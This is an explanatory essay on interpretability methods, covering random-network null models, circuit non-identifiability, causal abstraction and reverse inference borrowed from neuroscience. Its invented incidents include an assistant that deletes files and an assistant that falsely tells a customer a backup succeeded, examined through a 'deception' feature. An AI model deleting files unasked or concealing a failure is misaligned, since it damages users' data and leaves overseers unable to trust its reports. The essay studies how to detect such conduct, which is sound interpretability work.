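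When the test was to detect a concept with one feature, however, the frozen decoder matched full training in one setting, with both scoring 0.70. The frozen encoder scored 0.65, and guessing gives 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary. The test picks the best of 73,728 features for each concept, and some random features will correlate with almost any concept. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the concepts the model uses.

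They also trained four types of autoencoder on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. They conclude only that passing the standard tests isn't enough to show that an autoencoder has found real features, and that a new type should first beat the random baselines by a good margin.

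### A significance test with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the control into a formal test. The researcher runs her method on the trained network and obtains a score $T$, such as the accuracy of a probe. She then repeats the whole procedure on $B$ random networks, which gives scores $T_1$ to $T_B$. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

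If training made no difference, the trained network's score would come from the same distribution as the random networks' scores, so it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If three out of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04, because the trained network is included in both counts.

The number of random networks sets a floor. Even if the trained network beats them all, the p-value can't fall below $1/(B+1)$. With 20 random networks this is 1/21, about 0.048, which is just enough for a single test at 0.05. But BERT's standard version has 12 layers, and a researcher who tests each of them needs to allow for 12 tests. Bonferroni's correction requires

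$$\frac{1}{B+1} \le \frac{0.05}{12}$$

so she needs at least 239 random networks. The experiments below use 100, for a floor of about 0.0099, so no layer could pass this correction however well it scored.

Another way to account for the number of layers needs fewer random networks. After putting the layers' scores on a common scale, the researcher can record only the highest score in any layer of each random network and compare the trained network with those maxima, as in the permutation test for brain scans. This replaces 12 tests with one, so 19 random networks are enough at a threshold of 0.05.

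Running a probe on random networks takes little compute, but sparse autoencoders take more because each network needs its own. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end processor to train each autoencoder, so 19 random networks would take nine and a half days for a single layer.

#### Sentiment

The first experiment used 1,000 sentences from film reviews. For each layer of BERT, the researchers averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a linear probe to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those for the 100 random networks at any layer.

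A probe can manage this on a random network by learning the sentiment of words for itself. Suppose for simplicity that the layers pass the embeddings on unchanged. If a sentence has $n$ words with random embeddings $\mathbf{e}_1$ to $\mathbf{e}_n$, and the probe's weights are $\boldsymbol{\theta}$, the probe computes

$$\boldsymbol{\theta}^\top\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{e}_i\right) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \boldsymbol{\theta}^\top\mathbf{e}_i$$

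Each word adds a fixed value to the total. The probe learns from the labelled reviews to give "awful" a low value and "wonderful" a high one, so the network only has to represent the two words differently. Random layers partly scramble this sum, but evidently leave enough of it intact for the probe to use.

The experiment shows that better-than-chance accuracy, which probing papers often rely on, is very little evidence here of what training contributed. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The test may have found no significant difference only because it was too weak to detect one, and the trained model's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers.

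#### Parts of speech

In the second experiment, probes labeled each word in 500 sentences as a noun, verb or other part of speech. Accuracy in the trained model peaked in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found. Only those layers remained significantly better when compared with the random networks, and their advantage was considerably smaller than it was over the usual baseline of always choosing the most common label.

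Much of this task requires only knowing which word is present. "The" is almost always an article, and a probe can learn that from any network that gives "the" a consistent embedding. Context matters for words such as "run", which can be a noun or a verb. The other layers of BERT therefore do contain information about parts of speech, but a probe does not perform detectably better on them than on a random network.

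#### The location of places

The third experiment revisited a claim by Gurnee and Tegmark that language models represent space. The researchers averaged Pythia-160M's activations over the tokens in a place's name and trained a probe to predict the place's latitude and longitude from the average. They scored the probe by $R^2$, the share of the variation in coordinates it explained. This time the 100 comparison networks kept the trained embeddings, and only the layers above them were random.

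The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered the $R^2$ to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the final layers (about 25 standard deviations).

A difference of 25 standard deviations could still be small in $R^2$ if the random networks' scores varied very little. With a standard deviation of 0.002, for example, it would be only 0.05. The model's layers do seem to have learned something about where places are, although much of the information was already in the embeddings.

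### What each comparison rules out

Any claim of brain activity in the dead salmon was false because nothing in it responded to the photographs. A random network, however, does respond to its input, and different sentences produce different activations. If a probe can read sentiment from those activations, the information is there. The researcher is wrong only if they conclude that the network learned to represent sentiment.

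Heap and colleagues similarly concede that a sparse autoencoder may faithfully describe a basic computation that a random network does perform, such as preserving the sparse structure of its input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise distinguishes chance findings from mismatches between what a researcher measures and what she claims. The weak uncorrected correlations in random BERT look like chance findings, while the successful probes are mismatches.

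The comparison with a random network also doesn't show whether the trained network uses the information. A model may well rely on the word "awful" in a review, even though an untrained network would preserve that word just as well. If a probe does equally well on the trained and random networks, training did not create the information, or at least the probe could not detect a contribution from training.

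Which null model a researcher should choose depends on what she wants to claim:

| Comparison | What stays in place | What a clearly better score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network | The probe would have fitted any labels equally well |
| Random weights throughout | The architecture, and a consistent embedding for each word | Word identity and architecture explain the score |
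| Random layers with trained embeddings | The architecture, and whatever training put into the embeddings | The embeddings and architecture explain the score |
| One block of layers made random | The training of all the other layers | The score is independent of what that block learned |
| A partly trained copy | Everything the network had learned by that point | Later training added nothing |

Shuffled labels are the weakest comparison, but they can expose a leak between training and test data. If a researcher shuffles the labels among whole responses and retrains the probe that memorises which responses were correct, it will do almost as well on the meaningless labels, and she will know that something is wrong.

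The result for place names depends heavily on how the null model treats embeddings. Training shaped the embeddings, so the model as a whole did learn something about geography from text. A comparison with random embeddings would probably count all of that knowledge, whereas one that holds the trained embeddings fixed counts only the small contribution of the later layers. Both figures are correct, but a paper that reports only one without naming the null model will mislead some readers.

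Random weights can be chosen in different ways, and the choice affects how closely an untrained network resembles a trained one. Heap and colleagues found a closer resemblance when the random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained weights than when they were the model's weights at the start of training. They suspect that the scale of the weights explains the difference, because it affects how activations grow from layer to layer. A researcher could therefore make a result look more impressive by comparing the trained network with an untrained one whose weights have an unrealistic scale.

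Claims that single neurons correspond to concepts need another kind of control, such as a random rotation of a layer's activations, which mixes all its neurons together. If the claim is right, the original neurons should be easier to interpret than the mixed ones. The rotation is useless as a null model for a linear probe because it preserves everything the probe can read, so the probe would normally score the same before and after.

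The engineer whose assistant deleted files could train a sparse autoencoder on a copy of the model with random weights. If the copy also has a feature for urgent deadlines, the feature she found in the assistant may detect nothing more than the word "deadline". But she can't use the copy to study the deletions, because a random network produces gibberish and deletes nothing. A version of the assistant from before the deletions began would be more useful for that. If the deadline feature was just as active in that version, its presence can't explain why the behaviour started, although later training may have connected the feature to the command for deleting files.

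### When several explanations fit

According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, these controls address only part of the problem. The deeper fault is non-identifiability, meaning that the available evidence fits several incompatible explanations. More data of the same kind won't help, because each explanation will fit it equally well.

The paper demonstrates this with a system small enough to check by hand. An input $X$ is either 0 or 1, two internal parts copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of the parts is 1:

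$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \lor B$$

A researcher looks for the circuit behind this behaviour by setting everything outside each candidate to zero. Circuits containing only $A$, only $B$, or both all reproduce the output perfectly. Two researchers could therefore publish different one-part circuits, each with a perfect score.

Preferring smaller circuits, as scientists often prefer simpler explanations, makes matters worse here. It rules out the circuit with both parts, which is the only complete one, and gives no basis for choosing between the other two. The system would be the same if the two parts swapped names, so no criterion that treats the parts equally could favour one over the other.

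Better questions do settle it. Suppose the researcher forces $A$ to a chosen value in the real system and in each proposed circuit. Forcing a part has no effect on a circuit that leaves the part out. The outputs are then:

| | Nothing forced, input 1 | $A$ forced to 0, input 1 | $A$ forced to 1, input 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real system | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with $A$ alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with $B$ alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
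| Circuit with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both parts matches the real system every time. In general, further interventions can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. In a real network, it is hard to find interventions that distinguish the remaining explanations, because backup components may become active only on certain inputs and the researcher doesn't know in advance which parts can substitute for each other.

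*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied the problem in toy networks small enough to search exhaustively. According to the later paper's summary, the study covered two common strategies. A researcher can find a circuit first and then work out what its parts compute, or start with a candidate algorithm and look for matching parts of the network. Both strategies produced several incompatible explanations of the same network, even when its weights were random. Many circuits remained after the search discarded those that failed to reproduce the behaviour or contained superfluous parts.

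It isn't clear how far this carries over to large models. They have vastly more components that could form a circuit, which should make alternative explanations more common. But they also handle far more varied inputs than a toy network, which constrains any explanation that has to hold across all of them.

#### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction formalizes the approach of starting from a candidate algorithm. The researcher proposes an algorithm with named intermediate values and an alignment map that translates between those values and the network's activations. She then patches an intermediate value from one input into a run on another, in both the algorithm and the network. If their outputs keep agreeing, she concludes that the network implements the algorithm. This test is demanding when the map is simple, but it may test nothing when the map is complicated.

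Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, if the map can be arbitrarily powerful, it can match any neural network to any algorithm. The test would then succeed whatever the network was doing.

In an invented example, a network receives the state of two switches and correctly reports whether exactly one is on. One algorithm for this checks whether at least one switch is on and whether both are, and answers yes if at least one is on but not both. Another checks whether only the left switch is on and whether only the right one is, and answers yes in either case.

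| Switches on | Network's internal state | At least one? Both? | Only left? Only right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $\mathbf{s}_1$ | no, no | no, no |
| Right | $\mathbf{s}_2$ | yes, no | no, yes |
| Left | $\mathbf{s}_3$ | yes, no | yes, no |
| Both | $\mathbf{s}_4$ | yes, yes | no, no |

As long as the four internal states differ, a look-up table can translate them into the intermediate values of either algorithm. The test also creates combinations that no real input produces, such as "only left" from one run with "only right" from another. The map can assign these to any spare internal states that the rest of the network turns into the required answers. Both algorithms then pass, but the map performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

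Most studies avoid look-up tables by allowing only linear maps, so the proof does not overturn their findings. But it does make those findings depend on an assumption of linearity, which the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require. If a network stores a concept nonlinearly, a linear map may miss it. According to Sutter and colleagues, a researcher who allows nonlinear maps has no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in exchange for a better match.

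Linear maps aren't always restrictive either. If the four internal states in the example don't lie in a common plane, a linear map with a constant added can assign them any four values, including the intermediate values of both algorithms. The restriction starts to matter when there are many more inputs than dimensions, and when the researcher tests the map on inputs she didn't use to fit it.

Some interpretability researchers believe that a network implements one particular algorithm and that their task is to discover it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is compatible with this view, but it asks them to show that their evidence singles out that algorithm, or else to report all the explanations that fit. Suppose the engineer finds two circuits that each reproduce the deletions, one built around deadlines and the other around ambiguous instructions. If she reports only the deadline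 circuit and the company removes it, the assistant may go on deleting files. She should next try an intervention that would have different results under the two explanations.

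## Inferring a process from where activity appears

Once researchers accept that a brain region handles fear, or that a feature detects deadlines, they tend to infer the process from the activity. If a volunteer's amygdala becomes active during a new task, they conclude that the task frightened him. The primer *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* warns against this inference, using the same example. Pictures of fearful faces reliably activate the amygdala, but so do learning, surprise and attention.

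The standard analysis of this reasoning comes from Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* He sets it out in three steps:

1. In the present study, region Z was active during task A.
2. In other studies, region Z was active when people were using mental process X.
3. Therefore people doing task A were using process X.

Poldrack called this reverse inference and complained of an "epidemic" of it. In one of his examples, volunteers in a scanner could punish players who had let them down in an economic game. Effective punishment activated the dorsal striatum, which earlier studies had linked to reward, so the researchers inferred that punishing people is rewarding. In another, part of the reward system was more active in rats during pup suckling than after a dose of cocaine, and the researchers concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine".

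More often, researchers use the inference to explain a result they didn't expect, and Poldrack admits he has done this himself. Some papers acknowledge that they rely on it. *When Math Hurts* found that people with severe maths anxiety had more activity in the posterior insula while waiting to do maths. It interpreted this activity as a sign of an experience related to pain, but acknowledged that this was a form of reverse inference.

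In 2011, *The New York Times* published an article that argued, from activity in the insula, that people literally love their iPhones. Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists objected in a letter to the paper that studies of decision-making associate the insula more often with negative emotions than with positive ones.

### Why the inference is invalid but can still be evidence

Logicians call the error in the three steps affirming the consequent. If it has rained, the grass is wet, but wet grass doesn't prove rain, because someone may have left a sprinkler on. The argument would be valid if region Z were active only during process X, but few regions are anywhere near that selective.

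Wet grass is still a reason to suspect rain, and how good a reason depends on how often people run sprinklers. Poldrack therefore restated reverse inference with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence:

$$P(X \mid Z) = \frac{P(Z \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(Z \mid X)\,P(X) + P(Z \mid \text{not } X)\,P(\text{not } X)}$$

$P(X)$ is the prior, the probability that people are using process X before anyone looks at the scan. $P(Z \mid X)$ is the probability that the region is active if they are using it, and $P(Z \mid \text{not } X)$ is the probability that it is active if they aren't. The result, $P(X \mid Z)$, is the posterior.

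The calculation is easier with odds. A probability of 0.2 is the same as odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. In this form,

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(Z \mid X)}{P(Z \mid \text{not } X)}$$

The fraction is the Bayes factor. It measures the region's selectivity, which is how much more often the region is active with the process than without it. By a common convention, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, between 3 and 10 is moderate, and above 10 is strong. If a region is active in 80% of memory experiments and also in 80% of other experiments, its activity is not evidence of memory.

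### Language and Broca's area

Poldrack tested whether activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, indicates the use of language, a reverse inference that few neuroscientists would have questioned. He searched BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, and counted the comparisons that reported activity inside a 20-millimetre-wide cube placed at a point in this area.

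| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Active in the cube | 166 | 199 |
| Not active in the cube | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |
| Share active | 19.1% | 8.5% |

The Bayes factor is 19.1/8.5, or about 2.3, which is weak evidence by the usual convention. If a researcher starts with a probability of 0.5 that her task involves language, activity in the cube raises it to 0.69.

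A prior of 0.5 is too high for a process that the task wasn't designed to engage. Language accounted for 27% of the comparisons in the database, and using that as the prior gives a posterior of 0.45. The same figure comes directly from the table. Of the 365 comparisons that activated the cube, 166 were about language, so inferring language from activity in this part of Broca's area would have been wrong more often than right.

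The absence of activity is even less informative. Four out of five language comparisons had no reported activity in the cube, so an inactive cube lowers the probability that language is involved only from 0.5 to 0.47.

Poldrack also varied the size of the cube. The last two columns here follow from his Bayes factors.

| Width of cube | Bayes factor | Posterior from a prior of 0.5 | Posterior from a prior of 0.27 |
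|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 12 mm | 2.4 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 20 mm | 2.3 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 40 mm | 1.7 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

Smaller regions are more selective, presumably because larger ones include tissue with other functions. But fewer experiments report activity inside a very small cube, so the estimate for it is less certain. Researchers often use "Broca's area" to mean a structure with about the volume of a cube 27 millimetres wide, which is near the less selective end of the table.

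These figures are rough. BrainMap's categories are coarse, and a comparison filed under memory may well have had people silently rehearsing words, which would make the region look less selective for language than it is. But Poldrack took the cube's centre from an earlier study of language, which may have made the region look more selective. The prior is also just the share of experiments that scientists chose to run on language.

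A researcher has some control over the prior, though not over a region's selectivity. She can choose a task that very probably engages the process, or collect behavioural evidence. Poldrack's example of behavioural evidence comes from a study by Greene and colleagues, who scanned people as they considered moral dilemmas. They inferred from the active regions that "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several others, engage more emotion than impersonal ones. They also found that in personal dilemmas people took longer to call the harmful act appropriate than inappropriate, while the reverse held in impersonal ones. They attributed the delay in personal dilemmas to emotional conflict.

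That second line of evidence helps only if emotion causes the delay. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of this research, argues that the brain evidence fails anyway, because the regions in question are involved in many processes. It cites Klein, who judged such evidence an extremely weak test of the theory.

### Defences of reverse inference

Hutzler (2014), in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, argued that researchers should calculate the strength of a reverse inference for a particular task. This was a reply to some peer reviewers who had taken Poldrack's analysis to mean that reverse inference is always a mistake. If a region is active in 40% of all experiments that involve fear and 20% of those that don't, its activity favors fear by a Bayes factor of only 2. Among experiments in which people look at faces, the figures might be 60% and 6%, so the Bayes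 factor in a new experiment with faces would be 10. The region may also respond to mental arithmetic, but that doesn't matter if the task doesn't involve any.

Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepted Hutzler's analysis and pointed out that he had never called the inference wholly fallacious. He objected that researchers rarely have data from such similar tasks. They usually resort to reverse inference when studying something new and don't know what to expect, so the defence covers few of the cases that prompted the criticism.

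Machery's defence, also from 2014, drops the prior. As Calzavarini and Cevolani describe it in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, the researcher should compare two named processes by their likelihoods alone, that is, by how probable each makes the observed activity. If a region is active in 30% of fear experiments and 10% of surprise experiments, its activity favours fear over surprise by three to one, whatever anyone believed beforehand.

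The comparison is sound, but it shows only which of two processes the activity favours. Activity can favour fear over surprise without making fear likely, and a third process that nobody considered may fit better than either. The neuroscience papers that Poldrack criticised concluded that people were experiencing reward, and a comparison of likelihoods doesn't establish that.

Calzavarini and Cevolani distinguish between using reverse inference to justify a conclusion and using it to find hypotheses to test. In an example of the second use, Pauli and colleagues searched thousands of studies for the mental functions associated with activity in each part of the striatum. They found that one part was associated with working memory and arithmetic, which researchers had usually attributed to the cortex. The association had gone unnoticed because most earlier papers on those functions had concentrated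 on cortical regions. This use of reverse inference is hard to object to, because nobody has to believe such a hypothesis until an experiment has tested it.

### Testing theories without selective regions

A researcher can avoid the problem of selectivity by reasoning from theory to brain activity. Henson (2006), in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, looks for two conditions that involve different mental processes according to one theory but not its rival. If the two conditions produce qualitatively different patterns of brain activity, the evidence favours the first theory, regardless of which regions are involved or what else they do.

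Henson's example is a dispute about how people recognise words from a list. In one theory, people who say they "remember" a word and people who say they just "know" it differ only in the strength of a single kind of memory. In the other, the two answers draw on separate processes, recollection and familiarity. Henson and colleagues found that one region was more active for "remember" answers and another, in the right frontal lobe, was more active for "know" answers. Memory strength alone doesn't easily explain these opposite differences, though it could have explained more activity everywhere for one of the answers.

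Supporters of the single-process theory could still keep it by proposing that people who only "know" a word may check their answer more carefully, and that the frontal activity reflects the checking. Henson and colleagues ran a second experiment in which people rated their confidence. The frontal region was most active for unsure answers, whether the person called the word old or new, which fits the checking explanation better than one based on memory strength. The method therefore leads each new explanation to a prediction that the next experiment can contradict, though it never conclusively establishes what a region does.

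### Pain and the cingulate cortex

A bigger database should give better estimates of selectivity, but Poldrack's counts depended on staff who had sorted experiments into categories. *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data* (2011) introduced Neurosynth, which automatically extracts brain coordinates and frequent words from published papers. Neurosynth uses words as proxies for mental processes. For any word and any voxel, it can estimate how often papers that use the word report activity there, compared with papers that don't use it.

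*The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain* (Lieberman and Eisenberger, 2015) used this database to try to settle what one much-studied region does. The region lies on the inner surface of the brain, above the fibres that join its two halves, and different researchers have linked it to pain, self-control, conflict between responses and the detection of anything important.

Lieberman and Eisenberger knew about the fallacy and tried to avoid it. They first confirmed that many kinds of task activate the region. Then they used Neurosynth, with data from 10,903 studies, to test the reverse inference, from activity to process, at eight points along the region. The word "pain" had a statistically significant association with activity at seven of the points, "conflict" had one at a single point, and "executive" and "salience" had none. Among the several hundred psychological terms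 in the database, "pain" ranked first at six points. They concluded that pain is the only one of these processes that can be reliably inferred from activity in the region.

Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, rejected the conclusion in *Still not selective* (2015). His main objection is that Lieberman and Eisenberger compared Z-scores, which are p-values on another scale. A high Z-score is good evidence that an association exists, but it doesn't measure how strong the association is or how probable pain is when the region is active.

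The difference can be large. In a hypothetical database of 100,000 papers, 1,000 are about some process. A region is active in 20% of those 1,000 and in 10% of the rest.

| | Papers about the process | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Region active | 200 | 9,900 |

The Z-score for this association is about 10.4, close to the highest that Lieberman and Eisenberger found for pain in the region (11.98). Only 200 of the 10,100 papers that report activity, or 2%, are about the process. In a database a tenth of the size with the same percentages, the Z-score would be 3.3, but the share of papers about the process would still be 2%.

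#### What the prior does to the answer

Neurosynth's website gives every word a prior of 50%, so that users can compare rare topics with common ones. With that prior, the posterior probability of pain given activity in the regions most associated with it is 70 to 90%. But the word "pain" occurs in only about 3.5% of the studies in the database. When Yarkoni used 3.5% as the prior, the highest probability anywhere in the brain was about 20%, in the posterior insula. In most of the disputed region, it was no higher than 10%.

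Both sets of numbers come from the same data. A posterior of 85% from a prior of 50% implies a Bayes factor of 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. With a prior of 3.5%, the same Bayes factor gives a posterior of 17%. Lieberman and Eisenberger had warned readers not to treat a posterior of 0.82 as an 82% chance, because the posterior depends on the prior, but they then drew a conclusion that requires knowing the actual probability.

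When Yarkoni uses realistic frequencies for five processes, his best single guess from activity in this region is "motor", because about 18% of the studies use that word. He doesn't trust these frequencies either, because they reflect what laboratories like to study, and pain could be ten times as common in people's lives as in the database. He thinks every reverse inference requires choosing a prior, and that this choice will usually affect the answer more than the scan does.

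In their letter *Pain in the ACC?*, Wager, Atlas and colleagues checked by hand one of the points that Lieberman and Eisenberger had found highly selective for pain. Members of Wager's laboratory read the titles and abstracts of the first 240 of the 647 studies that reported activity within 8 millimetres of that point, and noted what each study was about. Pain was the topic of 12%, cognition of half, and social or emotional processes of a fifth. A later review, *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, reports that the same exercise gave 19% for attention, 12% each for emotion and memory, and 8% for language.

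With a sample of 240, the 12% figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points, and the letter doesn't present the first 240 studies as a random sample. Neither problem could raise the figure above 50%.

Lieberman and Eisenberger replied to Yarkoni that "selective" has a strong sense, in which only pain activates the region, and a weak sense, in which pain activates it more reliably than the other processes under comparison. They said they had meant the weak sense. Something like the weak claim may be true, since 12% is roughly three times the share of studies in the database that use the word "pain". But a reader who sees a region called selective for pain in a title will expect to be able to infer pain from its activity, and that inference would usually be wrong.

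Calzavarini and Cevolani think Yarkoni's pessimism goes too far. They note that neuroscientists haven't agreed on whether to rank explanations by the posterior probability or by the Bayes factor, and that the two can produce different rankings. If activity raises the probability of pain from 3.5% to 10%, the Bayes factor is about 3. If it raises the probability of "motor" from 18% to 20%, the Bayes factor is only 1.1. The activity is therefore stronger evidence for pain, even though movement is still more probable. The posterior is what matters to someone who wants to know what a particular volunteer was experiencing.

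Wager and colleagues also reject the search for a single best label. They estimate that the region has about 550 million neurons, of which only a small minority respond to pain.

### Decoding on new data

Neuroscientists can also estimate selectivity by decoding, which doesn't require a database of words. They train a classifier to distinguish mental processes by their patterns of brain activity, then test it on scans it hasn't seen. If those scans come from people or studies left out of training, the test measures how often the classifier detects a process and how often it raises a false alarm. A pattern over many voxels can also be more selective than any one region. Wager and colleagues cite a study that found separate patterns for physical pain and social rejection within the disputed region.

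A decoder learns to distinguish only the alternatives it was trained on. One trained to separate painful heat from no pain may do well by detecting anything that grabs attention, and researchers wouldn't notice until they tested it on something like a loud noise. Lieberman and Eisenberger make this point themselves, writing that a study of pain alone can't show whether pain explains a region's activity better than working memory does.

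Researchers have responded by training decoders on more kinds of experiment. Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), in *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping*, combined maps from many experiments. Rubin, Koyejo and colleagues (2017), in *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition*, designed a decoder that also uses prior information, so it can interpret the same activity differently in different settings. Both approaches still depend on how well the labels in the training data describe what people were doing.

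### From a feature's label to what a model is doing

When a labelled feature is active in a run that went wrong, researchers may read the label as a description of what the model was doing. This is the three-step argument Poldrack described, with a feature in place of a brain region.

The word "deception" in a feature's label has the same weakness as the word "pain" in Neurosynth, which indicates a paper's topic but doesn't establish what a volunteer felt. "Deception" would be an accurate label for a feature that responds to novels about con men, advice on spotting fraud and reports of perjury trials. But the feature might be inactive when the model itself misleads someone, and active when the model is honestly explaining how a scam works.

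Tests of labels don't usually address whether a feature carries out a particular process. The scores that Heap and colleagues used measure only how well a label predicts which texts activate the feature, so a label can score well by naming a topic. Even with labels for the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained in full, about one judgement in ten was wrong.

A label taken from the feature's top examples is also less reliable when the feature fires less strongly. The label describes the strongest activations, and weaker ones may have other causes, as some seemed to in InceptionV1's curve detectors. In an actual incident, the activation may be moderate.

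An accurate label doesn't show that the feature contributed to the output, and Guo and colleagues found that a strong association is a poor guide to whether it did. Ablating the feature is a better test of its contribution, but a successful ablation doesn't validate the label. For example, a feature labelled "deception" might really respond to announcements that a job is finished. Ablating it may stop the assistant from making these announcements, so the false ones would disappear along with the true ones. A better test of the label is to amplify the feature in unrelated conversations and see whether the model starts to assert things that it otherwise treats as false. The researcher should also amplify randomly chosen features by the same amount, since any large disturbance might make the model less accurate.

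### A "deception" feature in an incident

Suppose an AI assistant tells a customer that a backup succeeded when it failed. An engineer investigating the error finds that a feature labelled "deception" was active just before the false report. She wants to know whether the model registered the failure and concealed it, or misread the log.

She needs three numbers, all invented here. In test runs where the model knowingly gives a false report, the feature is active 80% of the time. In runs where it reports honestly, the feature is active 5% of the time. And when the company investigated earlier false reports, about one in 50 turned out to be deliberate. In 10,000 such reports, she would expect the following:

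| | Deliberate | Honest mistake |
|---|---|---|
| False reports | 200 | 9,800 |
| Feature active | 160 | 490 |

The Bayes factor is 80/5, or 16, which counts as strong evidence. But only 160 of the 650 false reports in which the feature is active are deliberate, so the probability of deception is about 25%.

The answer depends heavily on the prior. With the same feature, a prior of 0.1% gives a posterior of 1.6%, and a prior of 20% gives a posterior of 80%. If one engineer already suspects the model and another doesn't, the first will find the feature convincing and the second won't, though both may be reasoning correctly.

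#### Choosing the right false-alarm rate

The 5% false-alarm rate came from ordinary honest runs. In this run, the log contained an error message and the customer had written, "Please don't just tell me it worked." A feature that responds to the topic of deception might well be active after that request, whether or not the model was being deceptive. The engineer should therefore measure the false-alarm rate in similar conversations where the model makes an honest mistake. If that rate is 40%, the Bayes factor falls from 16 to 2, and the probability of deception falls from 25% to about 4%.

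This follows Hutzler's advice to calculate the strength of the inference for the particular task, although here doing so weakens the evidence. The hit rate needs the same scrutiny, because researchers often produce deliberate falsehoods by instructing a model to lie, and the feature may partly respond to the instruction. If the feature is active in only 40% of uninstructed lies in such conversations, the Bayes factor is 1 and its activity gives her no evidence about this incident.

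The false-alarm rate also depends on how she found the feature. Suppose the dictionary has 20 features with labels such as "deception", "manipulation" and "concealment", each active in 5% of honest runs. If they activate independently, at least one will be active in 64% of honest runs. If she would have accepted any of the 20 as a sign of lying, her false-alarm rate is 64%, even before she allows for the customer's remark. She can claim the 5% rate only if she chose this feature before looking at the run, much as preregistration requires of an experimenter.

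A stronger activation could be better evidence of a deliberate falsehood. If the feature exceeds a high threshold in 30% of deliberate falsehoods and in 0.5% of honest mistakes, a reading above the threshold has a Bayes factor of 60, which would raise the probability of a deliberate falsehood from the original prior of one in 50 to 55%. She would have to measure both rates in conversations like this one and choose the threshold without looking at the incident.

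#### A test that doesn't depend on the label

The engineer can also follow Henson and look for a condition in which the two explanations predict different outcomes. She reruns the conversation many times, replacing the error message with a plain statement that the backup has failed. The model should now usually report the failure if it had misread the log, but should usually still give the false report if it was concealing the failure.

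Suppose she thinks the false report has a 90% chance of persisting in most runs if it is concealment and a 10% chance if it is an honest mistake. If it does persist, the Bayes factor is 9. The probability of deception then rises from the 4% she got using the right false-alarm rate to about 27%, as long as the two pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation.

That is still well short of proof, but she has also learned that the log's wording probably wasn't to blame. Another possibility, besides concealment or misreading, is that the model might be ignoring the log and reporting success by default. She can test that next by giving it logs of successful and failed backups and checking whether its reports ever differ.

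## Which differences between brains and networks matter

An engineer can rerun a conversation with a language model hundreds of times with one line changed, but a neuroscientist can't do this with a volunteer, who would remember the first attempt. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, lists advantages of this kind in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He admits that he knows little about neuroscience, but his own job seems much easier to him. He thinks anyone who wants quick progress on networks should exploit these advantages "as ruthlessly as possible", because neuroscientists have only begun to understand the brain after decades of work.

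Each of the advantages removes some source of error, but several of the mistakes described so far have other sources.

### Exact and complete recordings

An fMRI signal is an indirect and coarse measure of what neurons do, whereas an activation is the actual number the network computes with. Olah adds that artificial neurons don't tire, and that a researcher who forgot to record something can go back and record it from the same, unchanged neurons. Researchers commonly record how every neuron in an image classifier responds to millions of photographs.

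A network's activity can be recorded completely and without a scanner, so scanner noise can't produce false activity like the dead salmon's. Complete recording also helps with hidden common causes. An analysis of the chip found a false link between two parts of the decoder, perhaps because an unrecorded circuit drove both. In a network, anyone with the weights can record everything that can influence a component. For the strongest commercial models, usually only the developer's own staff have the weights.

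Exact recordings don't show what a signal is for. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes linear probes as essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, in which neuroscientists train a classifier to read some property from activity across many voxels. The probe gets a cleaner signal, but inferring that a system uses a property because a classifier can read it is equally doubtful in both fields. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a study of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object. Better recordings would probably have revealed even more information that people weren't using.

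The exactness is also lost once a researcher switches from raw activations to the features of a sparse autoencoder, because this dictionary of features captures only part of the activity and depends on the researcher's settings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) discusses feature splitting, where different settings produce more or fewer features, some broad and some narrow. Researchers have no principled basis for choosing between the resulting dictionaries. Williams and colleagues think this is a problem only for people who expect a network to have one true set of parts. Biologists choose whether to study organs, cells or molecules according to the question, without asking which is the real level.

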